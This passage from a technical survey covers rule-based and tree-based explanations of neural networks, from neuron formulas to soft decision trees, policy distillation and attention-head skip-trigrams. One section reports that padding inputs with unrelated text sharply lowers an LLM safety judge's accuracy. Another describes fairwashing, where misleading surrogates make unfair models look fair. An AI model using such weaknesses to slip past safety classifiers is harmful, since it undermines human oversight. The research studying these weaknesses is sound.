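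Their main experiment used ResNet-18, an image network trained to recognise scenes. Each of the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position of the image, which produces a map of activations. The test images came with labels for every pixel, covering 1,105 concepts such as objects, parts, colours and scenes. For each neuron, Mu and Andreas enlarged the map to the size of the image and counted a pixel as active if the activation was in the neuron's top 0.5%. They then searched for a formula L over the concepts with the highest intersection over union (IoU):

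IoU = (pixels that are active and satisfy L) / (pixels that are active or satisfy L)

A beam search builds the formulas step by step. It scores all the single concepts and keeps the ten best. It then combines each of these with every concept using AND, OR and NOT, and again keeps the ten best.

Suppose a neuron is active on 50 of 10,000 pixels. The counts below are invented, but the last formula is one that Mu and Andreas found for a real neuron.

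| Formula | Pixels that satisfy it | Active pixels among them | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| water | 100 | 30 | 30/120 = 0.25 |
| water OR river | 120 | 40 | 40/130 = 0.31 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 60 | 36 | 36/74 = 0.49 |

Plain fidelity would be misleading here. The formula "water" agrees with the neuron on 99.1% of pixels, but the description "never active" agrees on 99.5%. IoU gives "never active" a score of zero because it ignores pixels that are neither active nor covered by the formula.

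The real scores were much lower than in this example. The average was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts, an increase of 68%. Some increase was inevitable, because a search that allows longer formulas can still return the short ones. But the longer formulas also corrected some labels. The best single concept for one neuron was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The ten-concept formula scored 0.17 and included baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, but excluded football fields.

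An IoU of 0.099 is low. If a formula covers as many pixels as the neuron is active on, this score means that the neuron is active on only 18% of the pixels that satisfy the formula. The rule "if L holds, the neuron is active" would then be wrong most of the time. Mu and Andreas suggest that noisy activations, mistakes by the neuron or concepts missing from the labels could account for the unexplained behaviour. The threshold also limits the score. A concept that covers 5% of all pixels cannot score above 0.1, even if every active pixel lies inside it. A low IoU may therefore mean that the neuron responds strongly to only part of a concept.

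Mu and Andreas also read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen neurons. They judged 69% to describe a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% to include unrelated ones. Some of the meaningful formulas needed interpretation. For example, Mu and Andreas read "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" as a detector of vertical rails, for which the dataset had no label. This interpretation is plausible, but it is a human guess that the IoU does not test.

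A high IoU can be uninformative too. In a second experiment, Mu and Andreas studied a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron's formula scored 0.586, but they called the neuron's function unclear. The formula required little more than a noun in the first sentence and the absence of a few words such as "sleeping" from the second. A formula that holds for almost every input scores roughly the share of inputs on which the neuron is active, so it scores high for any neuron that is often active. Another neuron, whose formula scored only 0.123, was easier to understand. It responded, among other things, to pairs with "man" in the first sentence but not in the second.

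The formulas also helped show when the networks go wrong. The image network was more accurate on inputs that activated well-described neurons (a correlation of 0.31), but the sentence network was less accurate on such inputs (−0.60). Mu and Andreas explain that judging whether one sentence follows from another requires more than a few word-matching rules, so a neuron that such rules describe well probably implements a faulty shortcut.

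The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) objects that Mu and Andreas do not validate the explanations and that a neuron's effect on the output remains unclear. The second objection holds for neurons in earlier layers but is less serious for the ones they studied, which feed directly into the final classification, so the weights give each neuron's contribution to each class. Mu and Andreas also used the formulas to design altered images and sentences that changed the networks' predictions.

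The original formulas describe only a neuron's highest activations, so La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, group the activations into several ranges and find a formula for each. Beam search can also miss the best formula, because it discards a formula that scores poorly at first even if adding another concept would make it the best. In *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) present an algorithm that calculates the highest score each partial formula could still reach and drops it only if another formula is certain to do better. This guarantees the best result among formulas built by adding one concept at a time, up to a limited length, typically three concepts.

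In the hardest setting, the exact search took about 96 minutes per neuron, similar to ordinary beam search. It found a different formula for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet, but the scores barely changed. Among neurons whose formulas differed, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18 and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet. Researchers in this field treat neurons scoring below 0.04 as uninterpretable. Better searching therefore does not explain much more of the behaviour. The limits come mainly from the available concepts, the length of the formulas and the choice of threshold.

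A formula can also imply something about a neuron that the dataset does not test, without this affecting its score. Beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but no image in the dataset shows a ball pit in a dining room. The exact search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same IoU and excludes only flowers in dining rooms, a combination that does occur.

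All of this requires labelled concepts. As *CoSy* (2024) notes, the method needs images with labelled regions and mainly suits convolutional neurons.

### Rules for language models that act as safety judges

If nobody has labelled the concepts, a language model can propose them. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (Gajcin, Miehling et al., 2025) uses this approach to describe guard models, which classify text as harmful or harmless. Its method, GloVE, starts by explaining single decisions. For example, one guard model wrongly classified a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. A separate language model listed possible reasons for each verdict, harmful and harmless. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the guard model's behaviour around one input, picked out the words that influenced the decision. Another language model then removed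 the reasons that these words did not support. The resulting explanation was "harmful BECAUSE cutting off heads, distressing imagery DESPITE culinary context, genuine inquiry".

GloVE turns many such explanations into general rules by repeatedly grouping similar concepts and replacing each group with a broader label. A separate program estimates how likely each concept is to imply the label, so that the label covers only concepts that belong under it. The final rules have the form "harmful IF u DESPITE v".

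The rules agreed with IBM's Granite Guardian on 71% to 98% of examples, depending on the dataset. The baseline, GELPE, which fits a decision tree to important words, agreed on 22% to 71%. For Meta's LlamaGuard, the rules agreed on 57% to 97% of examples, and GELPE agreed more often than the rules on five of the seven datasets. However, GELPE had very low F1 scores (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) on three datasets, which suggests that it mostly predicted the more common verdict.

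The highest fidelity figures are the least informative. HarmBench, where GloVE reached 98% for Granite Guardian, consists of harmful requests, so the description "always harmful" would also agree with a competent judge almost every time. XSTest is a better test because it mixes unsafe requests with safe ones that look dangerous. Fidelity there was 74% for Granite Guardian and 60% for LlamaGuard. Small differences between methods may also be noise, since Gajcin and colleagues' ablation study gives 74% instead of 83% for the same method, judge and dataset (OpenAI's moderation data).

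Gajcin and colleagues also tested whether the rules were robust to changes in the text. On the moderation data, pasting unrelated text before and after each example lowered Granite Guardian's accuracy by 29 percentage points, while the rules' accuracy rose by 4. They count this in GloVE's favour, but it is a defect for someone who wants to understand the judge, because the rules fail to reproduce a serious weakness.

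In a user study, 18 IBM employees predicted the judge's verdict on ten XSTest prompts. Those who saw GloVE's rules were right 60% of the time, compared with 58% for those who saw GELPE's. The difference is not significant, and neither figure is far above guessing. Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants struggled to understand the rules.

### Rules for graph networks

A graph network classifies linked items, such as scientific papers that cite one another. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) extracts rules for a simple graph network. The network combines the words in a paper with those in papers up to two links away, then applies a linear classifier.

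The method first looks for a set of word occurrences that is enough to guarantee the model's prediction for one paper. Suppose four occurrences contribute 5, 3, 1 and −2 to the lead of the predicted topic over its only rival. If an explanation keeps only the 5, in the worst case the 3 and the 1 disappear while the −2 remains. The lead is still 5 − 2 = 3, so the 5 is sufficient. The 3 alone is also sufficient, since 3 − 2 = 1. Both explanations are correct and neither can be shortened. The order in which the algorithm tries to delete occurrences determines which one it returns.

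The method then replaces the individual papers with distances, which gives conditions such as "this word is in the explanation, in a paper one link away". It fits a decision tree to the model's predictions and reads each path as a rule. On Cora, a dataset of 2,708 papers on seven topics, it reached a fidelity of 90.7% with 77 rules, while the earlier method LogicXGNN reached 78.6% with 318. On Citeseer, it reached 83.5% with 72 rules, and LogicXGNN reached 76.6% with 445. Its ten most widely applicable rules covered 79.8% of the papers in Cora, compared with 34.6% for LogicXGNN.

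These fidelity figures are less impressive than they look, because the rules' conditions concern words in the explanation, not words in the paper, and the algorithm computes each explanation for the topic the model has already predicted. To apply a rule to a new paper, a person would first have to run the model, which already gives the prediction. The rules summarise which words support which predictions, but they can't replace the model or predict its output. The model is also linear, so its roughly 10,000 word weights for Cora, together with the citation links, already describe it exactly. The rules are shorter, averaging about eight conditions each.

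### Faithful surrogates that mislead

Even a surrogate with perfect fidelity can misrepresent why a module produces its outputs. Suppose a module outputs 1 exactly when x₁ = 1, and x₂ happens to equal x₁ in every recorded input. The rule "if x₂ = 1, then the output is 1", with a default of 0, has a fidelity of 100% on those inputs, although x₂ has no effect on the module's output.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, show that this can happen with decisions about people. They built a classifier for bail decisions that used race and gender. They then searched for rules that matched its outputs without using those two features, and favoured rules that used features people consider relevant, such as previous time in jail. Such rules can match the outputs if the permitted features contain enough information to reconstruct race and gender. The classifier was itself a readable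 set of rules, so they could show people either those rules or the misleading explanation. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier if they saw the explanation than if they saw the actual rules.

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, describe how a company could do this on purpose to make an unfair model look fair. Their program, LaundryML, searches for rule lists that minimise

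(1 − β) × disagreement + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

Unfairness is the difference between two groups in the share of people given a positive decision. Setting β to zero gives an ordinary surrogate, and raising it makes the rules look fairer but somewhat less faithful to the model. The program produces many candidate lists, and the company could pick the most convenient one. On data about income and reoffending, Aïvodji and colleagues found rule lists that were faithful to the model but considerably less unfair than it was.

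A surrogate can make a model look fairer than it is while still agreeing with it on most cases. Suppose a model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, so its unfairness, measured as the difference in approval rates, is 0.2. A surrogate that approves 50 of each has an unfairness of zero, yet it can differ from the model on as few as 20 of the 200 people, a fidelity of 90%. Another surrogate with the same fidelity could approve 70 men and 30 women, making the model look twice as unfair as it is. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues later proposed, in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), using the range of unfairness among high-fidelity surrogates as an indicator of the risk. They also found that misleading surrogates can stay faithful for people outside the group used to build them, so checking new cases may not expose the deception.

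Defenders of surrogates reply that readable models are often less accurate, and Lakkaraju and Bastani themselves give this as a reason for explaining complex models. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, C4.5's trees were 3 to 13.5 percentage points less accurate than the networks, but TREPAN's trees were only 1.4 to 3 points less accurate. If that smaller loss is acceptable, the tree can replace the network, and its rules are then the real reasons for the decisions.

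Another argument for surrogates, noted by Aïvodji and colleagues, is that they need only the black box's outputs, while building a transparent model requires the cooperation of whoever trains it. This applies when an independent auditor builds the surrogate, but not when a company supplies one for its own model.

Correlated inputs can hide a rule's error, but this depends partly on how the inputs are sampled. TREPAN draws features independently, so x₁ and x₂ would differ in many of its invented inputs. If each is 1 half the time, the fidelity of the rule about x₂ falls from 100% to 50% on the invented inputs, which makes the error obvious. The unrealistic inputs that distort a tree can therefore also reveal which features the module uses.

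### When the network's interior makes the tree easier to find

Distillation means replacing a complicated model with a simpler one that imitates it, as in Frosst and Hinton's soft decision trees. In *Towards a theory of model distillation*, Boix-Adserà (2024) studies when such a replacement can be found quickly. Even if a network computes the same function as a small decision tree, finding that tree from the network's outputs alone is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. Boix-Adserà proves that the task becomes much easier with access to the network's activations, if they encode the tree's intermediate steps in a simple way.

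An intermediate step is the combination of conditions on a path that starts at the root. If a tree tests x₇ first and then x₂₀ when x₇ is 1, one step is "x₇ = 1 and x₂₀ = 0". Let φ(x) be the list of all the network's internal activations for input x. The assumption is that for every such combination S, there are fixed weights w_S, within a size limit, such that

w_S · φ(x) = 1 if S holds for x, and 0 otherwise

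This is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks store meaningful properties as directions in their activations. The algorithm uses it in two stages. First, for each single condition, it trains a linear probe, a small model that predicts a property from the activations. It keeps the conditions that the probes can predict, extends each by one more condition and repeats. Second, it assembles the surviving combinations into the tree that best matches the network's outputs.

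The method saves time by abandoning most combinations early. With 100 binary inputs, there are 19,800 combinations of two conditions. If only x₇ = 1 and x₇ = 0 survive the first round, only 396 need testing. Boix-Adserà proves that the activations cannot encode too many combinations with weights of limited size, so the list of combinations to test stays manageable. If all inputs are equally likely, the running time grows only polynomially with the number of inputs and the size of the tree. For other input distributions, it can grow exponentially with the tree's depth.

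Boix-Adserà tested the method on networks he had trained to imitate random trees of depth two to five over 100 binary inputs, five for each depth. With enough probes, it recovered every tree up to depth four. At depth five, it matched four of the five networks on all test inputs and the other on 97%. This took about 540,000 probes, while an exhaustive search would need roughly 2.5 billion. With only about 8,000 probes, the match fell to between 69% and 81%.

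These networks were ideal cases, because each had learned a small tree over named inputs. Boix-Adserà acknowledges that many networks learn functions that no small tree can represent. A successful probe shows that the activations contain a combination, but not that the network uses it. The theorem also takes the conditions as given, whereas a researcher studying a module in a language model would first need to know which properties to use as conditions.

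## Soft decision trees as summaries of a network

TREPAN and similar programs build a decision tree one split at a time. They can't use gradient descent, which trains neural networks through many small adjustments, because moving a threshold slightly usually leaves every output unchanged. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, removed this obstacle by letting each node send an input down both branches, with a probability for each. Gradient descent can then train the whole tree at once. They wanted to avoid interpreting hidden neurons, so they trained the tree to imitate the network's outputs and read the tree instead.

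### How a soft tree computes its output

Each inner node i has a bias b_i and a filter w_i, which contains one weight for every input. The node sends an input x to the right with probability

p_i(x) = σ(β(x·w_i + b_i))

and to the left with probability 1 − p_i(x). Here σ is the logistic curve and β is a constant that makes the decisions sharper. If the sum x·w_i + b_i is 1, the probability of going right is 0.73 with β = 1 and 0.95 with β = 3.

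The probability of reaching a leaf ℓ, written P^ℓ(x), is the product of the branch probabilities on the path to it. Each leaf has a fixed distribution over the classes k:

Q_k^ℓ = exp(φ_k^ℓ) / Σ_k′ exp(φ_k′^ℓ)

Training sets each leaf's parameters φ, and after that the leaf gives the same distribution for every input. Frosst and Hinton therefore call the leaves "bigots". The input affects only the probability of reaching each leaf.

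### Training the tree on the network's outputs

The loss for one input compares every leaf with a target distribution T and weights each comparison by the probability of reaching that leaf:

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P^ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_k^ℓ

The loss is small if the input mostly reaches leaves that give high probability to the right classes. This formula follows Frosst and Hinton's verbal description. Their printed formula takes a further logarithm of the double sum, which is undefined because that sum is negative.

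With this loss alone, training tended to get stuck with some nodes sending almost everything one way. The logistic curve is nearly flat there, so gradient descent makes almost no correction. Frosst and Hinton therefore added a penalty for unbalanced nodes:

α_i = Σ_x P^i(x) p_i(x) / Σ_x P^i(x)

C = −λ Σ_i [0.5 log α_i + 0.5 log(1 − α_i)]

P^i(x) is the probability that input x reaches node i, so α_i is the share of arriving inputs that go right. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69λ for an even split, 1.20λ for a 90:10 split and 2.31λ for a 99:1 split. An even split makes less sense near the bottom of the tree, where a node may have to separate two classes of very different sizes, so the penalty strength λ halves with each level of depth. Few inputs in each training batch reach the deep nodes, so Frosst and Hinton estimated α_i for those nodes from a running average over more batches.

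The target T combines the correct label with the network's own predictions. The label of a handwritten 3 gives only the class, while a network might assign 0.8 to "3" and 0.15 to "8", which indicates that this 3 looks a bit like an 8. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) explains that such soft targets contain information about the relative likelihood of all the classes. This information presumably helps the lower nodes most, since they receive little data and overfit easily.

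### Better accuracy, unknown fidelity

Frosst and Hinton tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), positions in the board game Connect Four (Connect4) and numerical descriptions of printed capital letters (Letter). The trees had a depth of nine for Letter and eight for the other two datasets. The table shows test accuracy.

| | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
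| MNIST | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letter | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

Distillation closed about half the gap between the tree and the network on MNIST but only a sixth of it on Letter. These 2017 results concern small classification problems, but they showed that a network can help train a better tree.

Frosst and Hinton do not report fidelity, the share of examples on which the tree and the network agree. If they tested both on the same examples, their accuracies limit fidelity to a range. On MNIST, the tree is wrong on 3.24% of images and the network on 0.79%, so they agree on between 95.97% and 97.55%. On Letter, they agree on between 76.9% and 85.1%. Even the MNIST range does not show whether the tree reproduces the network's mistakes, because the tree could repeat all 79 of the network's errors on the 10,000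 test images or none of them.

The omission makes sense because Frosst and Hinton wanted to replace the network, in Zhou's sense, rather than explain it. This is also why they mixed correct labels into the targets, even though doing so can lower fidelity.

### One path or all the leaves

A soft tree's prediction can be read in two ways, and they can conflict. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and that for some input the root sends 0.8 of the probability to the right, the right child sends 0.6 of its share to the right, and the left child splits its share evenly.

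| Path | Path probability | Probability of A at the leaf | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.432 |
| Right, left | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| Left, right | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Left, left | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.484 |

The most probable leaf predicts A with probability 0.9, but the average over all leaves gives A only 0.484 and so predicts B. More than half of the probability lies on leaves that favour B, yet the single path looks like a confident if-then rule for A ("right at the root, then right again, so A"). Turning graded decisions into one path discards those leaves, and the resulting rule does not show how much was discarded.

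Frosst and Hinton found that averaging the predictions of all the leaves was marginally more accurate than using the most probable leaf, but they used the single leaf because its prediction is easier to explain. In a tree of depth eight, explaining that prediction involves the eight filters on one path, while explaining the average involves all 255. The training loss depends on every leaf, so training does not optimise exactly the single-leaf version that people read.

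Raising β makes the two readings agree more often. Tripling it in this example raises the probability of the rightmost leaf to 0.76 and the average for A to 0.71, so both readings now predict A. But the averaged prediction was B before, so raising β makes the tree easier to summarise by changing the model itself.

The most probable leaf of a soft decision tree isn't always the one reached by taking the likelier branch at each node. Suppose the root sends 0.55 of the probability to the right, the right child splits evenly, and the left child sends 0.9 of its share to the left. The most probable leaf is then on the far left, with probability 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405, but the likelier branch at the root goes right. Crisp rules of the form "if x·w + b > 0, go right" take the likelier branch at each node, so they can lead to a different leaf from the one Frosst and Hinton use.

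### What the filters show

Each condition on a path tests a weighted sum of all the inputs. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a path with eight nodes contains 6,272 weights and eight biases. These conditions are oblique, and none of them is guaranteed to have a short description.

Frosst and Hinton mostly chose spatial data, such as images and game boards, because they could display the filters as pictures, which makes them easier to grasp. In a small MNIST tree, one node only has to distinguish 3s from 8s, and its filter responds to the two areas where extra strokes would turn a 3 into an 8. The root filter of the Connect4 tree separates games with pieces near the edges of the board from those with pieces in the centre, which Frosst and Hinton take as a fact about the game.

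The pictures show the tree's weights, which are learned in separate training, whereas the conditions in an exact tree for a ReLU network are computed from the network's weights. Frosst and Hinton write that the tree "works in a completely different way" from the network. The filter for 3s and 8s is therefore not evidence that any neuron responds to those two areas. It does suggest a hypothesis about the network, which a researcher could test by erasing strokes there and checking whether the network's output changes. It is a separate problem whether a picture of weights can be trusted even for the model it comes from.

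### Cutting each node down to one input

An obvious way to make a soft tree readable is to keep only one input per node. Researchers have mostly tried this on policies, which are models that choose an action in each state of a game or control task and are usually trained by reinforcement learning to maximize reward. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, trained soft trees directly as policies and then extracted ordinary trees from them. In their user study, people found decision trees and rule lists easier to interpret than a neural network, which supports the readability of the ordinary trees but not of the soft ones.

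The conversion keeps only the input with the largest weight and divides the bias by that weight to get a threshold. This can reverse a decision. For example, a simple controller for balancing a pole on a cart pushes right if 3θ + ω > 0, where θ is the pole's angle and ω its angular velocity, and left otherwise. If the pole leans right by 0.1 but is swinging back at 0.5, the sum is −0.2 and the controller pushes left. The converted rule is "push right if θ > 0", so it pushes right instead.

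In *CDT*, Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) measured how conversion affected soft trees that imitated a hand-written controller for CartPole. Before conversion, the trees agreed with the controller on about 94% of states and earned the maximum reward of 500. Afterward, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than guessing between two actions, and the reward fell to about 40. The researchers' own two-stage tree, which first computes a few intermediate quantities and then tests them, still agreed on 82% to 89% of states after conversion.

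Ding and colleagues also found that the trees changed from one training run to the next. In a spacecraft-landing task, the controller was itself a tree, so they could compare its weights with its imitators' weights. On their scale, two imitators differed by 0.50 on average, an imitator and the controller by 0.84, and an imitator and a random tree by 0.92. The imitators agreed with the controller on about 85% of states, but their internal structure was only slightly closer to the controller's than to a random tree's. Ding and colleagues conclude that imitating a policy with such trees is not a suitable way to interpret it.

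In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) compared conversion with distilling a neural network into an ordinary tree and with their own method, SYMPOL, which trains an ordinary tree directly. The table shows average rewards, where higher is better.

| | CartPole | Pendulum | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft tree | 500 | −310 | −124 |
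| Soft tree after conversion | 128 | −1343 | −221 |
| Neural network | 500 | −191 | 241 |
| Network distilled into a tree of depth 8 | 476 | −854 | −150 |
| SYMPOL | 500 | −323 | −57 |

SYMPOL avoids the loss from conversion, but on LunarLander it remains far behind the network. Its tree is the policy itself, not a post-hoc explanation, which makes it more useful for finding faults. On a maze task that SYMPOL had solved, Marton and colleagues could see from the tree that the policy had only learned to follow a wall and avoid lava. The policy failed when they moved the goal. Neural networks failed in the same way, but a tree distilled from one might not have revealed the problem.

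The same trade-off appears in later work. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) converts its soft trees by keeping the largest weight. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) found that a soft tree performed almost as well as a neural network and much better than ordinary trees, but it had over 400 parameters and was barely interpretable, if at all.

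### Why small errors compound in policies

A policy's actions determine which states it meets next, so a tree that imitates a network can drift into situations that its training data never covered. Suppose a tree disagrees with the network on 1% of the states that the network visits, and an episode lasts 200 steps. If the disagreements are independent, 87% of episodes contain at least one. An error that costs one unit and has no later effect adds up to an expected loss of only 200 × 0.01 = 2. But an error may also lead to unfamiliar states in which the tree errs at every remaining step. Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, cite the resulting worst-case bound on the cost J over T steps:

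J(tree) ≤ J(network) + T²ε

where ε is the rate of disagreement on the network's states. With these numbers, T²ε is 400, more than the 200 units an episode could lose, so a fidelity of 99% guarantees nothing about the reward.

VIPER, an algorithm by Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, addresses this by collecting states that the tree itself reaches:

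1. Play several episodes with the current policy, which is the network in the first round and the latest tree afterwards.
2. Label every visited state with the action that the network would choose, and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from these data, picking each state s with a probability proportional to V(s) − min_a Q(s, a).
4. Fit an ordinary decision tree to this set and repeat.
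5. Keep the best tree from all the rounds.

Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the network, and V(s) is the same quantity for the network's own choice. If the available actions are worth 100 and 98, the state gets a weight of 2. If they are worth 100 and 10, the weight is 90, because a mistake there would lose much more reward. VIPER needed 769 nodes for a perfect score on the video game Pong, with seven numbers such as the ball's position as inputs. DAgger, an older method that collects states in the same way but does not weight them, needed 7,967.

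Bastani and colleagues wanted trees that a computer could verify, but one of their checks shows that verifying a tree does not verify the network it came from. For a simplified Pong, VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly in 50 test games. A solver then found that the paddle can oscillate and miss the ball if the ball starts near the edge of the screen. The network did not have this fault. Bastani and colleagues added a node to fix the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses, but they could not tell whether the network had other faults.

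High reward is not evidence of fidelity either. Bastani and colleagues construct a corridor in which the network walks left and then steps down at one point, for a reward of T. A policy that always goes left agrees with the network everywhere except at that point and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the network almost everywhere but earns a reward less than one unit below T. The second policy is clearly the better controller, but it is useless as a description of the network.

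Li and colleagues object that VIPER's extra data include states that the network may never encounter, which distort the tree as a description. Their method, Dpic, uses only states from the network's own episodes. It also distinguishes between wrong actions. If three actions are worth 100, 99 and 10, VIPER treats the second and third as equally wrong, while Dpic penalises the third far more. It does this by choosing splits that minimise

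Σ_s [−A(s, tree(s)) + α · 1(tree(s) ≠ network(s))]

where A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is the advantage of an action, and the second term adds a fixed penalty α for each disagreement. On Pong, with trees of at most 80 nodes, Dpic earned about as much as VIPER. The states it visited were much closer to the network's, with a distance of 0.087 between the two distributions compared with 0.345 for VIPER. This is a useful test of whether tree and network behave alike over time, but it does not measure how often they choose the same action. *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) goes further and adds a fidelity measure to the reward, because earlier methods raised the reward while ignoring consistency with the original policy.

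The choice of test states matters as well. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) used decision trees to imitate networks that drove a simulated racing car from 96 × 96 pixel images. Soft trees could not complete the task. Ordinary trees of depth 16 or more agreed almost perfectly with the networks trained on single tracks and drove just as well. But the test images were a random tenth of the frames from the same laps, so most were nearly identical to images in the training data. The car also started from the same point every time. Such a tree may reveal little about how the network would drive on a different track.

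### Fuzzy rules and recent fidelity figures

Fuzzy rules are another way to keep decisions graded. A condition such as "the angle is large" holds to a degree between 0 and 1, and several rules apply at once. *Mission-Aligned Learning-Informed Control of Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes Takagi-Sugeno systems, in which each rule outputs an ordinary number or formula and the system averages these outputs, weighted by how strongly each rule applies. Suppose the rule "if the angle is large, push with force 10" applies to degree 0.6 and the rule "if the speed is low, push with force −10" applies to degree 0.4. The output is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Someone who read only the stronger rule would expect a force of 10, and reading only one leaf of a soft tree causes the same problem.

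Fuzzy summaries can be very short. In *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, Gevaert, Peck and Saeys (2022) nearly matched a network's performance on three standard tasks with only two to six rules. A person can account for the averaging across so few rules, but again, matching performance does not establish fidelity. *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning into Interpretable Fuzzy Rules* (2026) reports fidelity of 81.5% for fuzzy rules and 60.1% for decision trees. The fuzzy rules are clearly the better summary there, although they still differ from the network on almost one decision in five.

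Ordinary trees can do about as well on other tasks. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a tree with 100 leaves chose the same action as the network in 78.3% of test states, compared with 63.3% for a forest of 100 much larger trees. If disagreements were spread evenly, the tree would differ from the network about once every five decisions. Agreement rose to 99.9% when the comparison allowed the top three actions, but this is less impressive than it looks because the tree mostly uses two switching actions, and a list of three can include both.

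*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) fits each soft decision tree to the model's predictions near a single input. It measures fidelity as R², the share of the variation in those predictions that the tree accounts for. An R² of 0.8 does not mean 80% agreement, and it applies only near that input.

*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (2026) distils the decisions of a language model that supervises a running system into a tree of rules with readable thresholds. A rule starts with few conditions and gains more only when the language model contradicts it. The tree does not have to cover every case. It acts on a rule only after the language model has confirmed it in more than one episode, and cases without such a rule go back to the language model.

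## Rules and programs that describe attention heads

An attention head takes in a whole text rather than a fixed list of numbers, so a rule for it must state which earlier tokens matter and what effect they have. Researchers derived the earliest such rules directly from the weights of very small transformers. Both these rules and later methods run into difficulty because the attention a head gives one token depends on the other tokens in the text.

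### Skip-trigrams and competition

Elhage and colleagues studied transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs. In these models, the scores (logits) for the token that follows position i are

logits_i = W_U W_E t_i + Σ_h Σ_j A^h_ij (W_U W_O^h W_V^h W_E) t_j

Here t_j records which token is at position j, W_E turns tokens into vectors, and W_U turns vectors into a score for every possible next token. A^h_ij is the attention weight of head h from position i to position j. The first term depends only on the current token, so it acts as a table of word pairs (bigrams), such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Each head contributes two more tables:

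- W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E gives the attention score between every pair of tokens.
- W_U W_O W_V W_E gives the effect of each token, if the head attends to it, on the score of every possible next token.

Elhage and colleagues therefore describe such a model as a set of bigrams and "skip-trigrams". A skip-trigram has the form A … B C, where the earlier token A and the current token B change the probability that C comes next. For example, if "keep" occurs earlier and the current token is "in", "mind" becomes more likely. The tables also account for some odd mistakes. If a single head promotes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it must also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because each table entry relates only two of the three words.

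With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to knowing how to query a large database. They know how the algorithm works, but the tables are too large for anyone to hold in their head.

However, a large entry in these tables is not yet a rule, because the softmax makes a token's effect depend on all the other tokens. Elhage and colleagues mention this dependence only in a footnote. Suppose a head can attend to three kinds of earlier token, and "value" means the effect on the score of one particular next token:

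| Token | Attention score | e^score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of text | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Key | 2 | 7.39 | +1 |
| Distractor | 4 | 54.60 | −0.5 |

The output is the average of the values, weighted by e^score. With only the start token and the key, it is 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88. Adding the distractor changes it to (7.39 − 27.30) / 62.99 = −0.32. The distractor without the key gives −0.49, so if the two patterns acted independently, the output with both would be 0.88 − 0.49 = 0.39, which has the wrong sign.

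Most of the drop comes from the distractor taking attention away, not from its negative value. A distractor with a value of 0 would still reduce the output from 0.88 to 0.12. Four copies of the key make the output positive again, at (29.56 − 27.30) / 85.15 = 0.03, but three do not. The correct rule is that the output is positive if there are more than 3.7 keys per distractor, which can't be read from any single table entry.

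Competition also allows one attention layer to compute functions that independent skip-trigrams cannot. Suppose every text consists of A or B, then C or D, then Q, and the model should give a positive score after A C and B D and a negative score after A D and B C. If each earlier token made a fixed contribution, the contributions of all four tokens would have to add up to a positive number because of A C and B D, and to a negative number because of A D and B C, which is impossible. Two heads can solve the problem. If B is present, the first head attends only to B and adds nothing. Otherwise, it adds +1 for C and −1 for D. The second head does the same with A in place of B and the signs reversed.

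The tables still contain everything needed to calculate the output for a given text. But to know what a single entry usually does, a reader also has to know which tokens tend to occur together in the texts.

### Rules that connect features

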